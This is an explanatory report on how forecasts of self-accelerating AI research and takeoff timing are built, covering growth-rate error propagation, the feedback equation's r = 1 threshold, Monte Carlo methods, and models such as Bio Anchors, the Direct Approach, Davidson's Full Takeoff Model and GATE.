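# Uncertainty in forecasts of self-accelerating AI research and the timing of takeoff

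## What these forecasts predict, and how errors in growth rates become errors in dates

Forecasts of self-accelerating AI research concern a feedback loop. AI companies are giving their own AI systems a growing share of the work of finding better training methods. Better systems may then do more and better research, which helps produce even better systems. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965 and expected it to lead to an "intelligence explosion". Since 2020, forecasters have tried to predict when it would happen by measuring how fast the inputs to AI grow and using those growth rates in a model.

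The simplest of these models can be written on one line, but its inputs are uncertain. Forecasters know some of the growth rates only to within a factor of several. The fuller models also have one parameter with a critical value, and near that value a small error can change whether the model predicts an explosion at all.

### Compute, efficiency and takeoff

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Because it multiplies from year to year, forecasters measure its growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, puts growth for frontier language models at 5x a year since 2020, which is about 0.7 OOMs a year (log₁₀ 5 ≈ 0.7).

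Algorithmic progress is the fall in training compute needed to reach a given capability. If a new method matches last year's test scores on a third of the compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. The name is a little misleading because better training data also counts, so Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* prefers "software progress".

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to some base year. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives the example of one FLOP with 2025 methods being worth ten with 2020 methods. The measure is convenient because it puts bigger computers and better algorithms on a single scale. But it can mislead when a small model is trained on the outputs of a larger one. The small model can match older systems with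 very little training compute, which looks like a big gain in efficiency. As Epoch AI points out, this method reduces the compute needed for an existing capability without making a higher one possible.

Takeoff is the transition from AI that automates part of AI research to AI far beyond human ability, and takeoff speed is how long that transition takes. Writers choose different endpoints. Davidson measures from when AI could readily automate 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%. He calls the 20% threshold fairly arbitrary. Others measure from human-level AI to superintelligence, so a "three-year takeoff" in one forecast may include a period that another forecast leaves out. Davidson's shorter post on the report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, also separates capabilities from impact.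 He guessed that AI might go from being able to do 20% of tasks to 100% in about three years, but that businesses would still need around ten years to put it to work, provided the AI did what its developers intended.

### Automation, acceleration and speed

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), uses separate definitions to distinguish three questions that people often confuse: when AI will be able to do AI research, whether progress will then speed up by itself, and how fast it will go.

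Their test for automation is whether AI can make technical improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost. The test measures ability, so a company whose AI passes could still employ human researchers out of caution or habit, or because a regulator requires it.

Cunningham and colleagues use "self-sustaining acceleration" to mean that AI progress speeds up while human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. This condition matters because progress can speed up for years just from investors paying for more chips, which is little evidence that AI is accelerating its own development. A company might also automate its research completely and still see progress slow down, because the remaining ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows. In Cunningham and colleagues' models, machines that can design better machines therefore do not guarantee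 an explosion, although I. J. Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow.

A self-sustaining acceleration can still be gradual. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use "intelligence explosion" only when advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use the phrase more strictly, for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Two forecasters can therefore make the same numerical predictions but disagree about whether those predictions describe an intelligence explosion.

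### Gap over growth

The plainest forecast of when AI will reach some level ignores the feedback loop. Suppose that level requires a certain number of OOMs more effective compute than today's models have. Compute and efficiency multiply together, so their growth rates in OOMs add, and

years = gap / (compute growth + algorithmic growth).

Davidson calculates takeoff time as distance divided by average speed. He measures the distance from AI that can perform 20% of tasks to AI that can perform all of them. His best guess for that distance was 4 orders of magnitude, a ten-thousandfold increase, though he considered anything from about 1 to about 8 plausible.

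Take a gap of 4 OOMs, compute growing 5x a year and efficiency growing 3x. The rates are 0.70 and 0.48 OOMs, which add up to 1.18, and 4 divided by 1.18 is 3.4 years. If efficiency grows 10x a year instead, the total speed is 1.70 OOMs and the wait falls to 2.4 years. Other gaps give the following waits, in years:

| Gap | Efficiency grows 3x a year | Efficiency grows 10x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | 1.7 | 1.2 |
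| 4 OOMs | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 6 OOMs | 5.1 | 3.5 |

An error in the gap changes the wait by the same proportion, so halving the gap halves the wait. An error in one of the growth rates has a less than proportional effect, because compute and algorithmic growth both help close the gap. For example, raising algorithmic growth from 3x to 10x roughly doubles it in OOMs but shortens the wait by only about 30%.

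The formula assumes that both rates stay constant. In Davidson's own calculation, effective compute grew by only about 0.5 OOMs a year on average, partly because the largest training run cannot keep taking a larger share of the world's chips, so the same 4-OOM gap took eight years to close. The formula's date will be too late if AI systems start to help with research before the gap closes, because algorithmic growth will then speed up, and too early if the money for new chips runs short.

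### How the errors combine

Write G for the gap, c for compute growth, a for algorithmic growth and S for their sum, so that the waiting time T is G/S. Let δ stand for the standard deviation of whatever follows it. When the errors are small and independent, they combine in squares:

δS² = δc² + δa²

(δT/T)² ≈ (δG/G)² + (δS/S)².

Because the errors are squared before they are added, the largest one dominates. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x a year for compute growth, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.05 OOMs. For algorithmic progress, its researchers' best guess is 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.55 OOMs. The sum is then 1.70 OOMs a year with a standard deviation of 0.55, a relative error of 32%. Algorithmic progress accounts for 99% of the variance, so even a perfect measurement of compute growth would hardly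 improve the forecast.

If 2 to 6 OOMs is an 80% interval around 4, the relative error in the gap is 39%. If that error is independent of the 32% error in speed, the combined error is 51%. This is less than the 71% given by adding them, because the errors sometimes offset each other, as when the gap and the speed are both larger than estimated. The forecast is therefore 2.4 years, give or take 1.2.

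The formula is meant for small errors, so it is less accurate for errors of this size. Dividing directly by the speed at each end of the algorithmic range shows that the 4-OOM gap closes 8 months sooner at 50x a year than at 10x, but 20 months later at 2x. Dividing by an uncertain speed stretches the late side of the distribution, which a symmetrical "plus or minus" does not show.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption. If the errors in the two growth rates have a correlation ρ, the variance of their sum gains a term:

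δS² = δc² + δa² + 2ρ δc δa.

Errors in estimates of compute growth and algorithmic progress can be correlated in either direction. Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress by collecting past models, noting their compute and test scores, and crediting better methods with whatever improvement compute does not explain. If they overestimate compute growth, they therefore underestimate the contribution of methods. The two errors partly cancel, so the total speed is better known than either of its parts. In a forecast, the errors can add up instead. Epoch AI describes innovations that save more compute the larger the training run, so some of the measured gain in efficiency may be a by-product of scaling up. If so, a slowdown in compute growth would also slow algorithmic progress, and a forecaster who treats the two as independent would underestimate the delay.

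The gap and the speed can move together too. With ρ now the correlation between their errors,

(δT/T)² ≈ (δG/G)² + (δS/S)² − 2ρ (δG/G)(δS/S).

Davidson found that, in his model, the size of the gap and the speed at which developers cross it are negatively correlated. If human-level AI is easier to build than he thought, the gap is smaller, and developers cross it faster because they reach it while they can still claim a larger share of the world's chips for a single training run. Both effects make the date earlier. A correlation of −0.5 would raise the 51% error above to 62%.

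### The feedback equation

To ask whether progress speeds up by itself, a model has to let AI contribute to its own improvement. Most forecasters borrow an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ.

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and E is research effort, the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how strongly progress responds to effort, and it falls below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the field advances. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, A^(−β) E^λ. If β is above zero and research effort is fixed, that rate falls as A rises, so effort must grow to keep the rate constant. Specifically, β times the growth rate of A must equal λ times the growth rate of E. The ratio r = λ/β, which researchers call the returns to research effort, is therefore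 the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

Full automation changes what E is. Chan and colleagues reason that if AI does all the research, then on a fixed stock of chips the size of the workforce depends on how efficiently the AI runs. Double the efficiency and twice as many automated researchers fit on the same hardware, so E = kA for some constant k. They get the same relation when A measures efficiency in training, but only on the assumption, which they call potentially questionable, that a more capable model counts as proportionally more researchers. Substituting kA for E gives

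dA/dt = c A^(1+λ−β), with c = k^λ,

and the growth rate of efficiency becomes c A^(λ−β), which is the same as c A^(β(r−1)). Everything now hangs on the sign of the exponent.

When r is below 1 the exponent is negative. Each gain in efficiency enlarges the workforce, but ideas get harder faster than the workforce grows, and the growth rate sinks towards zero. When r equals 1 the two effects cancel and growth is exponential at a constant rate. When r is above 1 every doubling comes sooner than the one before it, and the solution of the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. This makes r = 1 the takeoff threshold of the model. If g is the growth rate at the start, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, write the time to infinity as

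T* = 1/(β(r−1)g).

Chan and colleagues treat the infinity as the point where the model breaks down, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited. They expect r to drop below 1 eventually as AI nears physical limits. They also note that economists have checked the equation against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates at issue here.

The table shows how much r affects the number of years efficiency takes to grow ten-thousandfold, and then ten-thousandfold again, on a fixed stock of chips. The calculations use β = 1 and start with efficiency growing 3x a year.

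| r | First 4 OOMs | Next 4 OOMs | Reaches infinity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 24 | 152 | never |
| 0.9 | 13.8 | 34.6 | never |
| 1.0 | 8.4 | 8.4 | never |
| 1.1 | 5.5 | 2.2 | 9.1 |
| 1.2 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 4.6 |

An estimate of r as 1.0 give or take 0.1 is tight by the standards of this field. For the first 4 OOMs, it gives a broad but ordinary range of 5.5 to 13.8 years. For the next 4 OOMs, progress could slow and take a generation at one end of the range, or speed up and take about two years at the other. In the gap formula, by contrast, a 10% error in the gap shifts the date by at most 10%.

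Crossing the threshold at r = 1 makes little difference at first. The first 4 OOMs take 8.8 years at r = 0.99 and 8.0 years at r = 1.01. The two paths diverge widely only if the loop keeps compounding, so the threshold matters in practice to the extent that the loop can run through many OOMs before some limit stops it. Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, and one of the 90% intervals that Chan and colleagues cite runs from 0.727 to 2.094.

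### Monte Carlo simulation and the kinds of interval

With this many uncertain inputs, forecasters mostly use Monte Carlo simulation instead of formulas for combining errors. They write down a probability distribution for each parameter, draw a value from each, run the model, record the date and repeat thousands of times. The share of runs with a date before 2030 is the forecast probability that the event happens before 2030. The method can handle large errors, lopsided distributions and thresholds. It can also handle correlated inputs if forecasters build the correlations into the draws.

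Simulation results can differ noticeably from a single run on best guesses. Davidson's best-guess inputs gave a takeoff of 5 years, while the median of his simulation was 2.9. Part of the difference arose because he excluded combinations of inputs that cannot occur together. The gap cannot be large if human-level AI needs little effective compute, and excluding pairs that broke this rule reduced the typical gap from 4 orders of magnitude to about 3.3. The middle 80% of his runs ranged from 0.8 to 12.5 years, which reflects what he knew more fairly than either central figure.

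The average wait can mislead when r may be close to 1, because halving the distance between r and 1 doubles the wait under the formula for T*. Li and colleagues prove that if a forecaster gives any real weight to values of r right around 1, the expected wait is infinite, even after excluding the cases where r is below 1 and no explosion comes. The average over a Monte Carlo sample then never settles, because larger samples keep turning up values of r even closer to 1, but the median does. Li and colleagues get a median wait of 17.3 months, with a 7.4% chance of waiting more than ten years, for a distribution that matches the interval just mentioned, counting only cases with r above 1. A forecast of this kind should therefore report the median, the percentiles and, separately, the share of runs that never take off.

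Simulations can take two kinds of interval as inputs. A 90% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 90% of repeated samples. A 90% credible interval contains 90% of the probability that a forecaster assigns, given the data and their prior beliefs. Epoch AI's range of 2x to 50x for algorithmic progress is a credible interval based on personal judgment, and its author says it might come out differently on another day. A Monte Carlo simulation that uses such a range also produces a statement of belief, even if it includes many thousands of runs.

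### Uncertain parameters and an uncertain model

A Monte Carlo simulation varies the numbers in an equation but not the equation itself, which may be wrong. Forecasters distinguish parameter uncertainty, which is about the numbers, from model uncertainty, which is about the equation. More data on r helps reduce parameter uncertainty, but no distribution over r, however wide, will produce behaviour that the equation rules out.

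Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that whether growth reaches infinity at a finite date depends on the form of the equation. When the rate of progress is a power of A, all growth faster than exponential does so. If the rate is instead A log(A), which could arise if each automated researcher benefits slightly from having more colleagues, growth still outpaces every exponential but never reaches infinity. Ord's more important change is to drop the assumption that feedback is continuous, since a real AI system has to finish training before it can help build its successor. If this cycle cannot become arbitrarily short, growth does not reach infinity at a finite date for any value of r. (Ord's r is the whole exponent on A, or 1+λ−β, and so differs from the r used here, although both have their threshold at 1.) Very steep acceleration remains possible, so the correction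 matters less for the next few years than for what eventually ends the process.

Another doubt is whether A should be a single number. The standard equation uses it for everything that makes AI better, but *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) splits it into capability (the share of AI research tasks that AI can do) and efficiency (the research output AI gets from each unit of compute on those tasks). In this model, gains in capability alone cannot sustain an explosion, because they spread a fixed stock of chips over more tasks without adding automated researchers. The standard equation counts both kinds of gain the same, so a forecaster who enters a single measured rate of "progress" cannot tell whether that progress comes from capability alone.

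Sometimes forecasters cannot tell from the data which functional form is right. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from four AI companies for 2014 to 2024 to fit two alternative formulas for how research labour and computing power combine. Cunningham and colleagues judge the findings inconclusive. A forecaster can run a simulation under each formula and report both results, or weight them by how plausible each formula seems. The weights are a matter of judgement, and they can change the final probability more than any of the growth rates do.

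## 2020–2023: the first forecasts built on training compute

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, turned the gap formula into a full forecast. Her report, usually called Bio Anchors, estimated when a company could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Her median estimate was 2050. Two more forecasts built on training compute followed in 2023. All three depended on how much compute such an AI would need, which nobody could measure.

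### Biological anchors

GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. To guess how much more compute developers would need, Cotra estimated how much computation was involved in the natural processes that had produced human intelligence. The smallest of these was one person's upbringing, since she estimated that a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 30 years. The largest was evolution, counted as all the computation in animal nervous systems over evolutionary history. These two anchors are more than 15 orders of magnitude apart.

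The middle anchors assume a neural network roughly as powerful as a brain. The compute needed to train one depends on the horizon length, which is how long the network must spend processing each training example. Davidson puts the difference between ten-second and one-month horizons at about 5 OOMs. Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them into a single probability distribution over the training compute required, measured in FLOP and assuming 2020 algorithms.

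The supply side of her forecast was much simpler, with a single trend for each factor instead of a distribution. She assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, that algorithmic efficiency would double at about the same rate, and that spending on the largest training run would rise to about $200 billion and then grow by 3% a year. The probability that transformative AI would be affordable by a given year was therefore the share of the requirement distribution below that year's effective compute, and nearly all the spread in dates came from uncertainty about the requirement.

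The estimate of algorithmic progress had the least research behind it. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, quotes Cotra as writing that she had spent less time on it than on any other main input. She relied mostly on one paper, in which Hernandez and Brown retrained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019. They found that the compute needed to match the performance of AlexNet, the 2012 model, had halved every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate because researchers could aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not yet at transformative AI.

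### The Direct Approach

In 2023 Epoch AI kept Cotra's division between a requirement and a supply of compute, but derived the requirement from language models instead of brains. Its Direct Approach starts with a scaling law, a formula that other researchers had fitted to more than 400 language models:

L = E + A N^(−α) + B D^(−β).

L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the amount of training text, and E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. As L approaches E, the model's writing becomes harder to tell from a person's. Epoch AI's researchers asked how much text an expert judge would have to read to tell reliably that a machine wrote it. If the judge would need more text than a scientific paper contains, they assume that the model can do science, and they count AI that automates science as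 transformative.

Two of the numbers in this argument came from polls of Epoch AI's staff. The first was the required length of text, which had an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A typical paper has about 5,600. The second was how much more text a human judge needs than an ideal statistical reasoner. The median was 53 times as much, and the 15th and 85th percentiles were 10 and 290. Judges who need more text are easier to fool, so a higher multiple lowers the compute requirement. Epoch AI then shifted the whole distribution downwards, because developers may find a way to automate science that takes less compute than imitating scientists perfectly.

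Unlike Cotra, Epoch AI also put distributions on the trends. Each simulated future drew its own growth rates and its own ceilings:

| Input | 80% interval |
|---|---|
| Growth in spending on a training run | 146% to 246% a year |
| Most that a training run can cost, as a share of world output | 0.0137% to 1.46% |
| Algorithmic progress in computer vision | 0.24 to 0.78 OOMs a year |
| Most that algorithms can improve | about 2 to 12 OOMs |

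A multiplier with a median of about two-thirds converted progress in computer vision into progress towards transformative AI. Growth followed its trend at first and flattened near a ceiling. For a trend value v and a ceiling l, the model used l(1 − e^(−v/l)). If spending and algorithms both reached their ceilings before the requirement was met in a simulation, the remaining gap closed only as fast as chips improved and the world economy grew. This helps explain the forecast's long tail. Its median was 2029, but its 80% interval ran from 2025 to 2084.

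The growth inputs were less certain than their intervals suggested, because an interval fitted to one set of data does not reflect how different the estimate would be with another reasonable set. Before October 2023, Epoch AI used an 80% interval of 34% to 91% a year for spending growth, which does not overlap with the later interval. The earlier interval was based on the trend for the very largest training runs, and the later one on the trend for all significant runs.

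Even so, the guesses behind the requirement could move the forecast by decades. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024) tested a version with a median of 2033. Multiplying the required length of text by ten, as if an AI had to pass for human over ten papers instead of one, moved the median to 2057. The median moved to 2076 if human judges were assumed to need only 2 to 5 times as much text as an ideal reasoner, and to 2039 with a milder change, to between 5 and 100 times. None of these values seemed wildly implausible to the testers. Changes in the other direction had little effect because the median was already close to the present.

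The scaling law was uncertain too. In 2024 Epoch AI's researchers tried to reproduce it by reconstructing most of the original data points from a graph in the paper, and found that the published formula did not fit them. When Convergence Analysis put Epoch's corrected formula into a copy of the forecasting code with somewhat different settings, the median requirement fell from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP and the median date moved from 2054 to 2044.

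### How the Full Takeoff Model works

Neither of these forecasts let AI speed up its own development. Davidson added that feedback in his Full Takeoff Model. He took the compute requirement for full automation from Cotra's distribution and raised it by a factor of 10, because doing all cognitive work is a higher bar than being transformative. This gave a median of about 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. His best guess was that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks would need four orders of magnitude less, or about 10³² FLOP.

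The evidence for those 4 OOMs was thin, as Davidson acknowledged. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which suggests 5 OOMs. A comparison of brain sizes suggested about 2. In people, a brain 10% larger goes with roughly five more IQ points, so a brain ten times larger would, "extrapolating heroically", add about 120. An artificial network ten times larger might need 100 times the training compute, which gives the 2 OOMs. Other considerations gave no clear number. The gap is smaller if a job is almost as hard to automate in part as in full, and larger than 5 OOMs if the hardest tasks need training over much longer horizons.

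Between the two thresholds, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* explains, the model interpolates. It then repeats the same calculation at each step in time:

1. Multiply algorithmic efficiency, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent to get the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. Use that figure to find the share of tasks AI can do.
3. Calculate how much this automation adds to software research, hardware research and the economy.
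4. Update algorithms, chips and spending, and start again.

In the third step, AI raises output in two ways. If it takes over a share x of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies output by 1/(1−x). Companies can also run far more AI workers than they had human ones, so more of the automated work gets done, though the remaining human tasks limit how much this helps. Davidson's best guess is that even unlimited AI labour would multiply output by at most 1/(1−x)³.

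| Share of tasks automated | Smallest increase | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25x | 2x |
| 50% | 2x | 8x |
| 75% | 4x | 64x |

Most of the acceleration therefore comes late, and the uncertainty about its size grows as full automation approaches.

Equipment is another limit, because neither people nor AI can do the work that machines do. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AI workers with no additional equipment would raise GDP about sixfold and the pace of hardware research about a hundredfold. In software research, the scarce equipment is computing power for experiments.

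The fourth step applies the growth equation to hardware and software separately. Davidson estimated that each doubling of cumulative research spending produces about 5 doublings of FLOP per dollar but only 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. The second number is r in the feedback equation. Because r is above 1, he thought software progress would more likely than not keep accelerating by itself after full automation, though he noted that costly experiments and long training runs, among other things, might prevent this.

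Davidson also assumed that companies and governments would "wake up" and increase investment faster once AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks. Labour in hardware research then grows by 17% a year instead of 4%, and labour in software research by 25% instead of 20%. The share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run roughly triples each year until it reaches a cap.

With rising human investment alone, crossing the 4-OOM gap took about 12 years in this model. Davidson's simpler calculation gave eight years because it left out some of the full model's bottlenecks. Letting AI help with the research cut the time from about 12 years to about 5. This feedback loop more than doubled the average speed, even though AI did only part of the research for most of those 5 years.

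### Which inputs moved the result

Davidson's Monte Carlo simulation ran the model 10,000 times. For each parameter, he chose a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value. Half the draws fell between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value. Some inputs were correlated, so a run with fast growth in software spending usually had fast growth in hardware spending too. No parameter could fall outside its chosen limits, so the simulation excluded any growth rate Davidson had not considered possible.

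He also ran an "aggressive" variant, which lowered the median requirement by 5 OOMs:

| | Main simulation | Aggressive variant |
|---|---|---|
| Median compute requirement | 10³⁶ FLOP | 10³¹ FLOP |
| Full automation, 10th percentile | 2029 | 2027 |
| Full automation, median | 2043 | 2033 |
| Full automation, 90th percentile | 2100 or later | 2054 |
| Takeoff, median | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Takeoff, middle 80% of runs | 0.8 to 12.5 years | 0.5 to 6.1 years |

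Each OOM off the requirement brought the median date forward by about two years. It also shortened takeoff.

Davidson ranked the inputs by moving each one from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The compute requirement affected takeoff speed most, followed by the size of the gap, the penalty for adding researchers who work in parallel, and the returns to software research. The other inputs in his top seven were how much easier AI research is to automate than other work, how strongly unautomated tasks hold research back, and how far extra thinking time can make up for a smaller training run. The growth rates of investment were not among them.

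Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which announced the model's public version, calls this sensitivity analysis "superficial". Changing one input at a time cannot show how inputs interact, and some inputs move the two main results in opposite directions. If the requirement for full automation stays fixed, a wider gap slows takeoff but makes full automation arrive sooner, because AI becomes useful for research earlier.

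This interaction appears when the same requirements go into Cotra's framework and Davidson's:

| Compute requirement | Gap | Bio Anchors | Full Takeoff Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ FLOP | 3 OOMs | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 4 OOMs | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ FLOP | 6 OOMs | 2062 | 2050 |

A difference of 6 OOMs in the compute requirement moves the date by 19 years in Bio Anchors but by only 12 in the Full Takeoff Model. AI gives more help on the way to a harder goal, at least if the gap widens along with the requirement. That assumption is another guess, but if it holds, feedback can make the date less sensitive to the requirement.

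### New inputs in the same model

In 2025 John Crox put newer data into the Full Takeoff Model, and Alexander used the results in his retrospective. Crox changed the growth rates first. Epoch AI's estimates at the time had training compute growing 4x to 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency about 3x, so effective compute was growing about 12x a year. The original interactive model had assumed about 2.5x. (Alexander's own comparison gives 10.7x against 3.6x, which is a smaller miss but still a large one.)

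Crox also lowered the compute requirement from 10³⁶ to about 2 × 10³² FLOP. He started from the AI systems of late 2024 rather than from the brain, and estimated their effective compute at about 10²⁷ FLOP. He judged that they could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks (range 1% to 10%). In Davidson's model, going from 1% to full automation takes roughly six orders of magnitude more compute, so Crox could work out how much more was needed.

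Because he also ran the model with each change alone, their effects can be separated:

| Inputs changed | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Growth rates only | late 2034 |
| Requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Together, the two changes shift the date by less than the sum of their separate effects, because faster growth saves fewer years when less growth is needed. Crox then manually slowed the growth of compute to allow for rising costs. His scenarios put full automation in 2026, 2027–28 or 2035, and he summarized the result as around 2030.

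Crox had weaker evidence for the larger of the two shifts. He could look up the growth rates, but no one had measured what share of research AI could automate. He inferred his 2.5% estimate from tests on research-engineering tasks and interviews with AI researchers, and he called this change the more debatable one. The uncertainty in Davidson's gap also carried over to his new requirement. In his conservative scenario, current AI could automate 1% of research tasks and had 8 orders of magnitude to go instead of 6, which raised the requirement back to 10³⁵ FLOP.

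In March 2025, Epoch AI released *GATE*, its own successor to the Full Takeoff Model. Davidson had set the growth of investment by hand, both before and after the "wake up", and had pointed this out as a weakness. *GATE* addresses it by having a hypothetical planner choose how much to invest each year to maximise the value of present and future consumption. Expanding the chip supply too quickly becomes very expensive, so the planner doesn't build everything at once.

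For automation, however, GATE uses Davidson's requirement and gap in an even simpler form. If C is effective compute, T the requirement, Δ the gap in OOMs and f₀ the share of tasks already automated, then the automated share between the two thresholds is

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀)(1 − log₁₀(T/C)/Δ).

If the gap is four orders of magnitude, each order of magnitude of progress automates another quarter of the tasks that remained at the start. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecast from the AI Futures Project, reports that GATE predicts full automation in 2034 at its median parameters.

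Some of GATE's other inputs are as uncertain as the requirement. Users can set the limit on total algorithmic improvement anywhere from 50x to 100 million x. Epoch AI calls this limit "highly speculative" and considered three ways to estimate it. A theoretical argument about image recognition suggested 10 billion x, a comparison with the human brain suggested 1 trillion x, and continuing the past decade's trend suggested 10,000x. The documentation gives the default as 10,000x in one place and 100,000x in another.

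### Was the requirement the main weakness?

The way the forecasters set up their models made the compute requirement the largest source of uncertainty. It accounted for nearly all the spread in Cotra's dates and came first in Davidson's ranking, and the untested guesses behind it could shift the Direct Approach's forecast by decades. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, rejected Bio Anchors partly because he did not trust the anchors at all. Alexander replied that the strangest anchors hardly mattered, because the high and low ones roughly cancelled out. Keeping only the brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. The median is therefore less arbitrary than it looks, but this does not test the remaining anchor.

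Alexander instead blames the growth rates, above all algorithmic progress, which Cotra and Davidson put at about 30% a year and Epoch AI later put at 200%. The gap formula supports his view that the error was large. He counts about 12 OOMs between GPT-3 and the goal. Effective compute growing 2.5x a year would cover that gap in 30 years, by 2050, while growth of 12x a year would cover it in 11, by 2031. In those 11 years, growth of 2.5x a year would cover only 4.4 OOMs, so underestimating growth delayed the forecast as much as overestimating the requirement by 7 or 8 OOMs would have.

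The anchors' range for the requirement was more than 15 OOMs wide, so an error of that size was small by comparison and the growth rates seemed unimportant. Marius Hobbhahn of the research group Apollo Research criticised Bio Anchors for treating its growth rates as fixed values, which made the forecast overconfident. Bio Anchors gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those Alexander reports as typical in 2026. If Cotra had used distributions for the growth rates, her forecast would have given more probability to early dates, and she would have had a reason to study algorithmic progress more closely.

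The requirement is still harder to estimate, because forecasters can check a growth rate after a few years but can confirm the requirement only once someone has met it. In 2025 the AI Futures Project dropped the comparison with the brain and estimated the requirement by extrapolating AI performance on a benchmark. Its forecasters considered the benchmark better evidence, although this method also assumes that a trend will continue far beyond the data.

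## 2022–2026: measuring how fast training compute grows

Training compute growth is much better measured than the other growth rate in the gap formula. Epoch AI estimates it from a database of more than 3,700 AI models. The published interval is narrow, but it covers only how well a straight line fits past models, not whether the line will continue.

### From single models to a growth rate

The first step is to decide which models to count. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI defined a frontier model as one that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Its later work on language models uses the top five.

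The next step is to estimate each model's training compute, which companies often do not publish. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the database, describes two main methods. If the size of the model and its training data are known, then for a typical language model

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed.

One way to estimate training compute is to count the operations the model performs. Each parameter, or adjustable value, takes about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when training adjusts the model. The other method multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' top speed and the fraction of that speed they reach in practice, typically 30% to 50%. OpenAI reported about 2,500 chip-days for its 2020 image model ImageGPT. With a top speed of 125 trillion operations a second per chip and 30% utilisation, that comes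 to 8.1 × 10²¹ floating-point operations (FLOP).

The last step is a regression of the logarithm of compute on release date:

log₁₀ Cᵢ = a + b tᵢ + εᵢ.

Cᵢ is the compute of model i, tᵢ is its release date in years, and εᵢ is its distance from the line. The slope b is growth in OOMs per year, so compute grows by a factor of 10ᵇ each year. Epoch AI uses a bootstrap to see how much the slope depends on which models are in the sample. It randomly draws a new list of the same length from the original, so that some models appear more than once and others not at all, then refits the line. It repeats this many times and takes the middle 90% of the slopes as the interval.

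Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that training compute grew 4.8x a year across 42 language models released since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4.1x to 5.6x. The fitted trend explains 91% of the variance in log compute. Epoch AI rounds the growth rate to 5x, with an interval of 4x to 6x, and its dashboard of 5 November 2026 still shows compute doubling every 5.2 months.

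The trend also roughly matches individual models. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020. Growth of 4x to 5x a year from there predicts 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵. This match is limited evidence for the trend, because GPT-4 was in the data used to estimate it. With only the data from before GPT-3, a forecaster would have found growth of 3.2x a year for notable models or 6.9x for frontier models. Those rates predict 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4. GPT-4's actual compute was probably in that range, but the range spans almost a factor of ten for a forecast of less than three years.

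### Training runs, the stock of chips and new chips

People often quote the 5x figure alongside growth rates for AI chips, which describe something else:

| Quantity | Growth a year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used in the largest language-model training runs | 5x | since 2020 |
| Total computing power of the Nvidia chips in existence | 2.3x | since 2019 |
| Total computing power of all AI chips in existence | about 3x | 2025 |
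| Computing power of the new AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5x | since 2024 |

The middle two rows are stocks and the last is a flow. If sales grow at a steady rate for long enough, the stock grows at the same rate, but its growth rate takes time to catch up after a change in sales.

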